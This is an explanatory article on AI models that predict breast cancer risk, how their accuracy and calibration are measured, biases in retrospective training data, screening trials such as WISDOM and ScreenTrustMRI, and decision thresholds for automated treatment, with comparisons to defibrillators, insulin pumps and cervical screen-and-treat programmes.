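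The last part, the additive hazard layer, produces a risk for each of the next five years. A model with five separate outputs could give a woman a 3% risk of cancer within two years and a 2% risk within five, which is impossible. Mirai avoids this by computing a starting value B and a yearly increment H that can never be negative:

risk within k years = σ(B + H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₖ)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose B is −5 and the five increments are 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The sum after one year is −4.6, which σ converts to a risk of 1.0%. The sums for years two to five give 1.3%, 1.8%, 2.2% and 2.7%. The sum cannot fall from one year to the next, so the cumulative risk cannot fall either.

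### Measuring a prediction

Researchers usually report Mirai's accuracy as a concordance index, which extends the AUC to events that happen at different times. Among pairs of women in which one is diagnosed with cancer while the other is still free of it, the index is the share in which the model had given the first woman the higher risk.

*Deep Learning Approaches with Digital Mammography for Evaluating Breast Cancer Risk* reports that Yala's team tested Mirai in 2022 on 128,793 mammograms from 62,185 patients at seven sites in the United States, Israel, Sweden, Taiwan and Brazil. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* (Pesapane, Nicosia and colleagues, 2025) reports concordance indices of 0.76 to 0.81 for Mirai on test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, compared with AUCs in the mid-0.60s for Tyrer–Cuzick. At the Boston hospital, 41.5% of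 the women who developed cancer within five years were in the top tenth for risk according to Mirai, compared with about 23% in the top tenth according to Tyrer–Cuzick.

That is a large improvement, but most women in the high-risk group would still not develop cancer within five years. If 150 of 10,000 women develop cancer in that time, the 1,000 women at highest predicted risk would include 62 of them. The other 938 women in the high-risk group would stay free of cancer, and the remaining 88 cancers would occur among the 9,000 women outside it.

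The concordance index also does not measure whether the predicted risks are the right size. Doubling every woman's risk would leave the order, and so the index, unchanged. Calibration does measure size. Among women given a 3% risk, about 3 in 100 should develop cancer. A model can predict the right total number of cancers and still rank women poorly. For example, a model that gave every woman the population's average risk would get the total right but have an index of 0.5, the same as guessing. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found that the number of cancers among 3,110 Mexican women was 0.99 times what Mirai had predicted, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.25, but the concordance index was only 0.63. For the 685 women examined on one make of machine, the index was 0.55, though with so few women the interval was wide.

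Clairity Breast, which the FDA authorised under the name Allix5, gives a woman's five-year risk as a percentage. Innolitics' *Allix5* lists 485,746 training examinations from 22 sites and a pivotal study of 77,511 examinations from 44,112 patients at five other sites. The AUC was 0.70, against a target of more than 0.64. This means that if a woman who went on to have cancer is paired at random with one who did not, the woman who had cancer has the lower score about three times in ten. The studies of Mirai covered different women and counted cancers differently, so comparing their results with these would not show which model is better.

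Under the FDA's order (2025), hospitals should consider the score only after a radiologist has finished interpreting the mammogram, and it must not be the sole basis for a clinical decision. The software accepts images from only two Hologic systems. Manufacturers of this type of device must compare predicted with observed risk across the whole range of risks, and separately by site, demographic group and imaging system. They must also monitor performance after sale. The agency warns that a patient may take a low risk to mean no risk and stop attending screening. Patients could now make this mistake. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston has begun offering the score, and that patients can request it at a routine appointment.

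More information about each woman improves the ranking, though often only slightly. Pesapane and colleagues describe a Swedish model whose AUC for two-year risk was 0.73 from images alone, 0.74 with lifestyle factors and 0.77 with genetic data as well. *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms* (Jiang, Bennett and Colditz, 2025) found that, among 206,929 women in British Columbia, a model that included earlier mammograms predicted five-year risk better than a single mammogram did.

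### What past records leave out

All these models were trained on retrospective data, the images and records that hospitals collected while caring for patients. The hospitals did not collect this data to answer the question each model is now meant to answer.

Screening records leave out people who never attend screening. A model has no images to learn from for women who have never had a mammogram, and tests on stored images cannot measure its errors on them. Even studies that recruit openly have this problem. WISDOM, an American trial of risk-based screening, let women from all 50 states join online, yet 85% of its participants had had a mammogram within the previous two years and only 6% had never had one.

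Among people who attend screening, doctors confirm disease only in those they investigate. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI offered MRI to women whose mammograms radiologists had read as normal, and 36 of the 559 women scanned had cancer. Ordinary records would have listed all 559 as negative at the time. Researchers can correct some of these labels by waiting two years or more for later diagnoses. A woman whose tumour goes undetected for longer stays in the data as healthy, and training pushes the model to give her a low risk score.

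Treatment also distorts the records, because it lowers the observed risk of the people who most needed it. In a classic example from the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could send the others home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A system that followed the model's predictions would have sent them home. The researchers chose not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, because nobody could tell what similar errors it had learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case and reports the same pattern in a model whose workings a person could inspect.

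WISDOM's records could mislead a model in the same way. The trial advised its 291 highest-risk women to have a scan every six months, and none of them developed a cancer of stage IIB or above, meaning a large tumour or a smaller one that has spread to nearby lymph nodes. If the ratio of their cancer rate to other women's had been the same for advanced cancers as for invasive cancers, about three of them would have had an advanced cancer, so the zero may be partly luck. But a model trained on these records to predict advanced cancer might rank women with dangerous gene variants among the safest and recommend screening them less.

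Developers also often train a model to predict something that is easy to count instead of what they care about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that selected American patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future medical costs as a stand-in for their need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

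Breast cancer models have a milder version of this problem, because they use a cancer diagnosis as a proxy for a cancer that will do harm. Some diagnosed tumours would never have caused symptoms or death, which is called overdiagnosis. Many of these are in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the milk ducts. In the Swedish comparison, Mirai's detection AUC was 0.95 for in situ cancers and 0.87 for invasive ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training labels did not distinguish the two types, so the model concentrated on in situ cancers, which often appear as bright, easily seen specks of calcium.

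Records of risk factors have gaps. In WISDOM, 9% of women did not know their family history, and the researchers had no breast density measurement for 15% of one group and 18% of the other. They estimated the missing densities, but a system error skipped this step for 63 women in one group, who therefore never received a screening assignment. A model can also miss risk when the records are complete. Of the participants who carried a high-risk gene variant, 30% reported no family history of breast cancer, so a model without genetic data would miss their inherited risk.

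### What a 5% risk means for one woman

If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 women a five-year risk of 5%, about 50 of them will develop breast cancer within that time. The model cannot distinguish those women from the rest, or it would have given them different risks. The 5% is the frequency of cancer among women who are similar on the information the model uses. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* notes that the older risk models likewise estimate the average risk of women with similar risk factors, not the risk of an individual.

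If the model used other information, the same woman would belong to a different group. An invented population shows how far this can go. Of 10,000 women, half have dense breasts and half have a family history, in every combination:

| | No family history | Family history |
|---|---|---|
| Breasts not dense | 25 cancers in 2,500 women (1%) | 125 in 2,500 (5%) |
| Dense breasts | 75 in 2,500 (3%) | 175 in 2,500 (7%) |

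A model that uses only breast density assigns a risk of 5% to women with dense breasts and 3% to everyone else. A model that uses only family history assigns 6% to women who have one and 2% to women who don't. A woman with dense breasts and no family history therefore gets 5% from the first model and 2% from the second, while a woman with a family history but without dense breasts gets 3% from the first and 6% from the second. The models rank the two women in opposite orders, even though both models are perfectly calibrated.

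A third model that used both facts would give them risks of 3% and 5%. These figures are more informative, but each is still an average over 2,500 women, and a genetic test would divide each group again.

Real models disagree in this way too. The software in ScreenTrustMRI put 4,103 women in its highest score category, but only 682 of them were in the highest category of breast density. In WISDOM, adding a score based on many small genetic differences changed the risk category of 10 to 14% of women. If software acted on such scores without a clinician, whether a woman got an extra scan could depend on which product her hospital had bought.

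### Risk is not benefit

Choosing a treatment requires estimating how much it would change the patient's risk, which is her risk without the treatment minus her risk with it. A model trained on past records estimates how often patients developed disease under whatever care they happened to receive, so it doesn't directly estimate either of these risks.

Two women with the same cancer risk can benefit by very different amounts from the same preventive drug. Some of these drugs block hormones, so they prevent only tumours that need hormones to grow. For example, a drug might halve the risk of hormone-sensitive cancers in two women who each have a 4% overall risk. If such cancers account for 3.5 percentage points of the first woman's risk, the drug reduces her overall risk to 2.25%. If they account for only 1 point of the second woman's, her overall risk falls to 3.5%. If a score reported 4%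 for both, they would get the same drug, with the same side effects.

A woman at higher risk of breast cancer may even benefit less from MRI than a woman at moderate risk whose dense breast tissue could be hiding a tumour. If a woman's tissue is easy to see through on an ordinary mammogram, MRI adds little, however likely she is to develop cancer.

Researchers can estimate a treatment's benefit with a randomised trial, which assigns the treatment by chance so that the groups should otherwise be alike. They can also compare treated and untreated patients in existing records and adjust for the differences between them. The second method works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patients' outcome, and nobody can check that assumption from the records alone. In the pneumonia data, patients in intensive care might well have died more often than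 others because doctors sent the sickest patients there. A comparison that ignored this would make intensive care appear to increase deaths.

Trials have shown that acting on breast density can reduce interval cancers. DENSE, a Dutch trial, offered MRI to women aged 50 to 75 who had extremely dense breasts and a normal mammogram. Interval cancers were about 50% less common among women invited than among those not invited, and more than 80% less common among those who had the scan. The 50% figure is more reliable, because women who accept an invitation may differ from women who decline. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that interval cancers fell by around half in J-START, a Japanese trial that added ultrasound to mammography for women in their forties.

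### ScreenTrustMRI

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first results of ScreenTrustMRI, a trial in which Swedish researchers tested whether software could select women for MRI more effectively than selection by breast density. Their own program, AISmartDensity, averages three scores, which estimate a woman's underlying risk, how likely her tissue is to mask a tumour, and whether the image contains signs of cancer. The masking score is a sensible step from predicting risk towards predicting who will benefit from MRI, since it is meant to identify women whose mammogram may have missed a tumour.

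The program scored the mammograms of 59,354 women at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. A woman was eligible if radiologists had found nothing suspicious and her score was in the top 6.9%. Of the 3,821 women invited, 1,315 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 of them to MRI, and 559 had the scan.

Radiologists found cancer in 36 women, or 64 per 1,000 scans. DENSE had found 16.5 per 1,000, so Salim and colleagues call their method nearly four times as efficient. The exact ratio is uncertain because the two trials took place in different countries and age groups, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The invasive tumours had a median size of 13 mm, and only three of the 36 women had cancer in their lymph nodes. The scans also led to follow-up tests for 59 women who had no cancer diagnosis at the time of the report. Of these, 35 had a benign biopsy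 and 24 had an unexplained finding that doctors had not biopsied.

In 16 of the 36 women, the masking or risk score was higher than the cancer-signs score. An earlier test on stored images had suggested that the cancer-signs score alone would work about as well as all three together. That test could not have found this pattern, because the women in it had not had an MRI to look for what their mammograms had missed.

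Salim and colleagues calculate that the 36 cancers are 63% of those that would otherwise have appeared by the next screening round in the whole population from which the 559 women came. This assumes that every selected woman has the scan. In the trial, 34% of those invited agreed to take part, and 84% of those assigned to MRI attended. If uptake in a programme were the same, and women who declined had the same cancer rate, the figure would be about 18%. It might be higher, since more women would probably accept an MRI than would join a trial that gave them an even chance of one.

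The trial's published results show that the software selects women with hidden tumours, but not how much those women gain from finding them early. The main outcome is whether fewer women in the MRI group than in the control group have an advanced cancer within 27 months. Follow-up was due to end in August 2025, and no result for this outcome appears to be public yet. The program's developers ran the trial and have applied for a patent, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

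### WISDOM

WISDOM tested a broader change, in which a woman's risk determined when she was screened, how often and by what method. Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues reported the main results in *Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening* in December 2025. The trial randomly assigned 28,372 American women, aged 40 to 74, to annual mammograms or a risk-based schedule, and followed them for a median of 5.1 years. The risk estimate combined a questionnaire, breast density, tests of nine genes and the score based on many small genetic differences. The trial used no image-reading AI, so the results support the idea of risk-based screening but not Mirai or Clairity Breast.

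The risk-based group had four categories:

- Highest risk (2% of women): alternating mammograms and MRI scans every six months.
- Elevated risk (8%): a mammogram every year.
- Average risk (63%): a mammogram every two years.
- Lowest risk (27%): no screening until age 50 or until their risk rose.

The risk-based group had 21 cancers of stage IIB or above and the annual group had 31, or 30 and 48 per 100,000 women per year. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 50 more per 100,000 in the risk-based group, which would have allowed the rate to double. The confidence interval ran from 40 fewer to 4 more, so the result would also have met a much stricter limit. The interval includes zero, so it does not establish a reduction, but the university's press release, Fernandez (2025), *UCSF Study Finds a Better Way to Screen for Breast Cancer*, claims that the approach "can lower the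 chance of more advanced cancers".

The trial missed its other main aim of reducing biopsies. The risk-based group had 1,029 and the annual group had 943, a difference that could be due to chance. The risk-based group also had 8% fewer mammograms and about 50% more MRI scans.

Adherence to the assigned schedules was 45 to 60% in the first years and 20 to 30% later. Women at low risk had more mammograms than the trial recommended and women in the annual group had fewer, so the two groups received more similar care, which tends to make results similar. WISDOM is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for telling a woman of 43 that she can skip screening, because many women who got that advice had mammograms anyway. Pesapane and colleagues recommend that programmes limit how far they extend screening intervals based on an AI score, and set rules in advance for stopping if interval cancers rise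 among low-risk women. MyPeBS, a European trial of risk-based screening, is due to report in 2027.

WISDOM already automated part of the process, with a risk model assigning each woman's screening schedule and an online portal delivering it. But a genetic counsellor contacted women with high-risk gene variants, and a breast health specialist contacted those in the top 2.5% of risk for their age. Options for high-risk women included preventive drugs, and in the highest-risk group the share taking them rose from 5% to 10%. That is about 15 more of the group's 291 women on treatment, each of whom could discuss it with someone first.

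## When a score is strong enough to justify treatment

A system that started treatment by itself would need a rule for how likely disease must be before treatment is worth the harm it can do. Doctors usually make this judgement without writing down numbers. Two American physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, turned it into a formula in 1975 and developed it further in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

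### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. If she has it, treatment leaves her better off by an amount B than she would be without treatment. If she doesn't, treatment leaves her worse off by an amount H. Averaged over many such patients, treatment gains pB and costs (1 − p)H, so it is worth giving when

pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B)

The fraction on the right is the treatment threshold. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the threshold is 10%. If the benefit and harm are equal, it is 50%. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, point out that the rule accounts only for the risk of a wrong diagnosis. Treatment can also fail in someone who is ill, so B must be an average that includes the failures.

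The rule needs a different form when the score predicts future disease. A five-year risk of cancer is the chance of the event a preventive drug is meant to avert. A designer who entered that risk as p and also used it to work out B would count it twice. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, avoid this by comparing the untreated risk with the drug's harm divided by the share of the risk that the drug removes. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of patients. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only at a risk above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would be 5%.

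The threshold can also help to judge a whole program. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure called net benefit, which subtracts the false positives from the true positives after weighting them by the threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of people tested. At a threshold of 10% the weight is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. A program with a net benefit of 0.005 does as much good as one that finds five sick people in every 1,000 tested and raises no false alarms. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and a program that scores below zero does more harm than good.

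### Treating every positive result

In this example, software with a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% screens 100,000 women, 800 of whom have breast cancer. Gommers and colleagues reported these rates for MASAI's AI group, in which radiologists worked with the software, so the example assumes that software alone could do as well.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 644 | 1,488 | 2,132 |
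| Negative | 156 | 97,712 | 97,868 |
| Total | 800 | 99,200 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 644 out of 2,132, or about 30%. If the system sent every woman with a positive result for surgery, surgeons would operate on 2.3 women without cancer for each woman with it. This would be worthwhile only if the benefit of an operation to a woman with cancer were at least 2.3 times the harm to a woman without it. The net benefit would be 479 true positives per 100,000 women at a treatment threshold of 10%, and minus 844 at a threshold of 50%.

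The 30% figure is an average over all the positive results, but the treatment threshold applies to each patient's own probability. A woman whose score only just exceeds the cut-off is much less likely to have cancer than one with the highest score, so the average overstates her risk.

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran Mirai on 114,229 stored mammograms from San Francisco to study which examinations a hospital could safely leave unread. One of their cut-offs was a score of 0.20, which they set using Youden's J, a common rule for finding the score at which sensitivity plus specificity is highest. Of the 29,009 examinations above this cut-off, 641 (2.2%) were of women with cancer. A score of 0.20 therefore doesn't mean a 20% chance of cancer, and a hospital would have to convert it to a probability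 before comparing it with a treatment threshold.

Just above the cut-off, the cancer rate was lower still. The paper's table implies that 32 of the 3,857 examinations scoring between 0.20 and 0.23 were followed by cancer, or 0.8%, which is almost the same as the rate among all the women. The rates are so close because Youden's J selects the point where raising the cut-off slightly removes the same share of the cancers as of the healthy examinations, so examinations near it contain the same mix as the whole population. A hospital that used this cut-off to start treatment would be assuming, probably without knowing it, that the benefit of treating a woman with cancer is about 130 times the harm of treating a healthy one. That may be reasonable for having a radiologist look at the image, which is what Bernstein and colleagues had in mind, but it would be absurd for surgery.

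### What a biopsy adds

Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper describes two thresholds for the probability of disease when a further test is available. If the probability is below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the upper one, she should treat without testing. If it is in between, she should test and act on the result.

An invented example shows how wide the range of probabilities that justify a biopsy can be. Suppose treatment gives a woman with cancer 100 points of benefit and does a healthy woman 50 points of harm. Without a biopsy, the threshold for treatment would be a 33% chance of cancer. Now suppose a biopsy is never wrong and does any woman 2 points of harm. It is worth doing once the chance of cancer exceeds 2%, because 2% of 100 points is 2. It remains worth doing up to 96%, because at that level the 4% chance of needless treatment also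 amounts to 2 points of expected harm. A program that skipped the biopsy would need a score corresponding to at least a 96% chance of cancer to justify treatment.

For most women, a mammography score is probably far from strong enough to justify treatment. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 541 women whose examinations they had read as normal until the software alerted them. Of these women, 204 (38%) had cancer, even though the software had rated the images highly suspicious and a radiologist had then agreed. These cases were harder than average, since a radiologist had overlooked them at first.

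Across PRAIM as a whole, the probability of cancer rose at each step from screening to biopsy. Radiologists recalled 19,330 of the 461,818 women and recommended a biopsy for 4,824, of whom 2,881 had cancer. The share with cancer was 0.6% among all the women, 15% among those recalled and 60% among those sent for biopsy. Three quarters of the recalled women did not need a biopsy because ultrasound or further X-ray views were enough.

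Eisemann and colleagues put the positive predictive value (PPV) of biopsy, the share of biopsies that found cancer, at 64.5% in the AI group and 59.2% in the control group. The AI group's advantage depends on their statistical adjustment, since the raw figures were 59.0% and 60.5%. PPV reflects how much the doctors knew just before the pathologist looked at the tissue, not the accuracy of the biopsy itself. If surgeons had operated at that point, about one woman in three would have had an operation for a cancer she didn't have.

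In the worked example, confirming the 644 cancers at the same PPV would take about 1,000 biopsies, if the extra imaging missed none of them. Of the women without cancer, around 350 would have a biopsy, about 1,140 would avoid one, and hardly any would have surgery. Even without surgery, a false alarm can do harm later. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* notes that women who have had a false alarm are less likely to attend later screening, although their long-term risk of cancer is higher.

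An automated path therefore needs a biopsy, which involves several steps. A person or machine must guide the needle to the right spot, because a sample taken beside a tumour may look benign. Software would then have to read the tissue and notice if a benign result did not fit an alarming image. Even when human pathologists read the tissue, a biopsy can miss invasive cancer. Wu, Bartak and Sharma (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ*, report that 20% to 50% of patients diagnosed with an early, non-invasive cancer are found after surgery to have an invasive one.

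### Overdiagnosis

A biopsy also can't correct for overdiagnosis, because the pathologist finds real cancer cells even in a harmless tumour. A woman with such a tumour counts as a true positive in every figure above. Treatment can only harm her, though she will probably believe it saved her life.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites estimates of overdiagnosis from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on the method. If 10% of the 644 detected cancers were overdiagnosed, the share of positive results in women who could benefit from treatment would fall from 30% to 27%, and if 50% were overdiagnosed, it would fall to 15%. The same review puts the reduction in breast cancer deaths from organised screening at 20 to 30%, so early diagnosis benefits many other women.

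The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), a cancer confined to the milk ducts that may become invasive or may never spread. PRAIM found much more of it with AI support. The table gives cancers detected per 1,000 women after adjustment.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCIS | 0.8 | 1.4 | +68% (+30% to +117%) |
| All invasive cancers | 4.8 | 5.2 | +8% (−4% to +21%) |
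| Stage 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −8% (−26% to +15%) |
| Invasive, grade 1 (usually slow-growing) | 0.9 | 1.2 | +30% (+1% to +68%) |
| Invasive, grade 3 (usually fast-growing) | 0.8 | 0.6 | −29% (−48% to −1%) |

DCIS accounts for more than half of the additional cancers. Removing it may have spared some of these women an invasive tumour a few years later, and Eisemann and colleagues think such early detection may explain part of the increase. Alternatively, radiologists using the software may have found more cases of harmless disease, which surgeons then removed.

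A more sensitive test cannot reduce advanced disease the first time it is used, so the stage 2 figure does not support the second reading. The women with stage 2 tumours already had them when they arrived, and any reduction from earlier detection would appear only at later screenings. For the same reason, the lower rate of grade 3 cancers does not show a benefit. PRAIM counted the tumours that radiologists detected, so a lower count could mean that they missed some. It could also easily be chance, because the confidence interval only just excludes zero and the researchers made many such comparisons.

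Counting invasive cancers in the following years would distinguish the two readings. If the additional DCIS was dangerous, invasive cancers should fall by a similar amount. The follow-up planned for PRAIM may be too short to show such a fall, because DCIS often grows slowly.

MASAI offers some support for the hopeful reading. Its AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the control group, and 43 of the more aggressive types, compared with 59. Differences of this size could still be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues also report that AI support did not raise sensitivity for in situ cancers, but it could still have found more of them, because sensitivity includes only cancers that are eventually diagnosed. DCIS rarely causes symptoms between screenings, so a case that radiologists in the control group missed would usually be absent from the calculation.

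Finding more DCIS matters partly because doctors treat nearly all of it. Healio's *Active monitoring safe for some patients with low-risk ductal carcinoma in situ* (2024) reports that almost every patient has surgery, with or without radiotherapy, and lists chronic pain, altered body image and poorer quality of life among the possible effects. The COMET trial compared offering the usual treatment with close monitoring in nearly 1,000 patients with low-risk DCIS. After two years, 4.2% of the monitored group and 5.9% of the usual-treatment group had an invasive cancer in the same breast, according to *Active monitoring with or without endocrine therapy*.

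Part of that difference may arise because surgery reveals invasive tumours that were already there, while in monitored women they stay hidden for longer. Two years is also short, and ESMO's *Active monitoring promising for women with low risk ductal carcinoma in situ* (2025) reports that the investigators want longer follow-up before they call monitoring safe in the long run. Still, COMET makes it doubtful that B is large for low-risk DCIS. A system trained on past records would learn to operate on these women because surgeons did.

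### Who sets the values

The formula requires values for B and H, but people disagree about them. Vickers and colleagues describe a man with young children who wants any dangerous prostate cancer found early, and another who dislikes invasive procedures. The first might reasonably accept a biopsy at a much lower risk of cancer than the second. *Circulating Thioredoxin 1 as an Adjunct to Mammography for Breast Cancer Detection* gives 1% to 30% as the plausible range of thresholds for further breast cancer tests. At 1%, finding one cancer is worth 99 false alarms, and at 30% it is worth just over two.

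*Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the balance between the two harms "typically subjective". In a clinic it also depends on the doctor, since some intervene more readily than others. Software with a fixed threshold would at least treat patients with the same score alike, and anyone could inspect and dispute the threshold.

The people who choose the cut-off might not discuss values at all. Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, tested three mammography programs on the records of 663,606 patients in Moscow. Replacing Youden's J with their own rule raised the highest sensitivity among the programs from 72% to 99%, and lowered the lowest specificity from 75% to 48%. At that specificity, more than half of healthy women would test positive. Pamova and colleagues call their measure net benefit, but it differs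 from Vickers and Elkin's. It places the cut-off where two curves cross, without requiring anyone to state how many false alarms one detected cancer is worth.

Besides Youden's J, Bernstein and colleagues tried a cut-off at which automatic clearing would cause no overall increase in missed cancers. It cleared 36% of examinations, compared with 75% under Youden's J. To calculate this cut-off, they assumed that radiologists with fewer images to read would catch 30% of the cancers they had previously missed, a figure they chose purely for illustration.

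### Consent and refusal

Djulbegovic and colleagues include the patient's values in the threshold by multiplying the treatment's harm by how bad the patient considers it relative to the disease. The more effective heart drug from earlier has a threshold of 5%. This rises to 10% for a patient who thinks the side effect is twice as bad as a heart attack, and falls to 2.5% for one who thinks it is half as bad.

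Suppose both patients have a risk of 6% and the system prescribes the drug to everyone above 5%. The first patient gets a drug that, by her own values, she should not take. She can refuse it if she learns the odds and understands that the prescription reflects somebody else's view of strokes. If both have a risk of 4%, the system prescribes nothing. The second patient then misses a drug she would have wanted, and a right to refuse doesn't help her because nobody has offered her the drug.

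Studies of image reading have avoided this problem. In PRAIM, the sites informed women about the software, and the ethics committee waived individual consent. Every woman could still talk to doctors before any treatment. A system that operated on patients or prescribed treatment could not rely on the same arrangement.

A defender of automation could reply that patients can state their preferences in advance. When a woman books her mammogram, a form could ask how many biopsies she thinks are worth doing to find one cancer among women like her. If she answers ten, the software could apply a threshold of 10% to her alone. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* already built the patient's values into the rule, combining the probability of disease with the patient's own valuation of her current health.

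For recalls and extra scans, this could work quite well. The question is simple, the woman can change her mind at the appointment, and her answer may be a better guide than a busy doctor's guess. But the scores would have to be calibrated. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a model whose predictions are all ten times too low. A man with a 40% risk of dangerous cancer would hear that it was 4% and decline the biopsy, which would be the wrong decision even though his preference had been carefully recorded. They also describe their method as a research tool, not one for direct use in the clinic.

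Treatment is harder to decide in advance, because the sensible choice depends on facts that do not yet exist when the woman fills in the form. She may want surgery for an invasive tumour but monitoring for low-risk DCIS, or accept the removal of a lump but not of a breast. A form that covered every combination would be very long, and few people could answer it well about diseases they don't have. Her answers could also go out of date between screenings if she had a child or developed another serious illness.

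The system could instead wait for the biopsy result and ask her then, when it can present her actual options. The delay would be short, and the process would be much closer to how doctors now obtain consent. But a woman with DCIS would probably want to know whether hers will ever spread, which neither software nor surgeons can currently tell her.

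## Treatment given without a clinician's order

Some machines already treat patients without a clinician deciding on each treatment. They differ in what they measure, what treatment they may give, how much they can give at once, how soon a mistake shows and whether anyone can undo it. These differences largely explain why an automated defibrillator in an airport is allowed to shock a patient's heart, while no software is allowed to start chemotherapy based on a scan.

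### Defibrillators and insulin pumps

An automated external defibrillator records the heart's electrical activity through two pads on the chest. If it detects ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping blood, it prompts a bystander to press the shock button. Fully automatic models deliver the shock themselves. The energy of each shock is preset. The device checks the rhythm again after about two minutes of chest compressions, so it can detect a rhythm it missed earlier.

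The task is easier than screening because people attach defibrillator pads only to someone who has collapsed. Dangerous rhythms are therefore common among those tested, and few positive results are false. Waiting for a doctor would also be very dangerous, because the chance of survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% with every minute without treatment.

False alarms are a bigger problem for implanted defibrillators, which monitor people who are well most of the time. MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, compared the usual settings with a higher heart-rate cut-off that limited treatment to very fast rhythms. The higher cut-off reduced inappropriate treatment by almost 80%, and fewer patients died. The choice of cut-off mattered a great deal even though the device had a simple signal to interpret and only one permitted action.

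Closed-loop insulin systems are for people with diabetes who depend on insulin. A sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level every few minutes, and software raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin from a pump. A doctor prescribes the system and chooses its starting values, but nobody approves each dose. In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, the average time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with a closed loop and stayed at 59% in the comparison group.

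Too much insulin can kill, and no one can take it out of the body. But the pump gives it in small amounts and caps the total. Later readings show the effect, and an alarm warns the user, who can eat sugar. The most dangerous fault would be a sensor that reads too high for hours, because the software would keep giving more insulin than the user needed, though the cap would limit the harm.

### Cervical screening and treatment in one visit

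Cervical screening comes closer than any other imaging programme to treating people on the result of a test. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancers, usually after years of precancer, meaning abnormal cells on the surface of the cervix. In rich countries, a woman who tests positive for HPV returns for a closer examination, then a biopsy, and perhaps again for treatment. Where clinics are few, many women never come back, so screen-and-treat programmes test and treat them on the same day, often without a biopsy result.

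Treating people without a firm diagnosis can work. Denny, Kuhn and colleagues (2005) reported a randomised trial of 6,555 women in South Africa. In one group, nurses froze the cervix of women who tested positive for HPV. Six months later, 0.8% of this group had high-grade precancer or cancer, compared with 3.6% of the delayed-treatment group. The nurses treated women on the basis of the HPV test alone, so many of those treated had no precancer.

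Later programmes try to reduce unnecessary treatment. *Point-of-care testing with Xpert HPV for single-visit, screen-and-treat for cervical cancer prevention* describes a South African project in which the HPV test was positive for 857 of 3,062 women (28.0%) at its standard cut-offs. The researchers changed the test's settings to count only the more dangerous virus types and require stronger signals, which reduced the number of women who qualified for treatment to 530 (17.3%). Almost all the women got their results the same day, after a median wait of about an hour and a half.

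The PAVE strategy, which the US National Cancer Institute is leading in several countries, adds an image to HPV testing. According to *Design of the HPV-automated visual evaluation (PAVE) study*, a woman takes her own sample for the HPV test. If she is positive, a health worker photographs her cervix and a deep-learning program evaluates the picture. The program's result and the virus type are combined to estimate her risk, and women at high risk have either thermal ablation or an operation that removes the abnormal area with a wire loop. In thermal ablation, the health worker holds a probe heated to about 100°C against the cervix for 20 to 30 seconds to destroy the surface tissue.

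A program used in this way has to give the same result for two photographs of the same cervix. Ahmed, Befano and colleagues tested this in *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening* (2023), using 17,013 images of 9,462 women. Their program sorts photographs into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or worse. It classified one photograph as normal and the other as precancer in only 0.69% of image pairs. However, it confused normal tissue with precancer in 3.4% of cases. It was therefore more consistent than accurate, and a second photograph would rarely expose its mistakes.

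Those results come from stored images. Results on how well the whole PAVE strategy selects women for treatment in clinics do not appear to be public yet.

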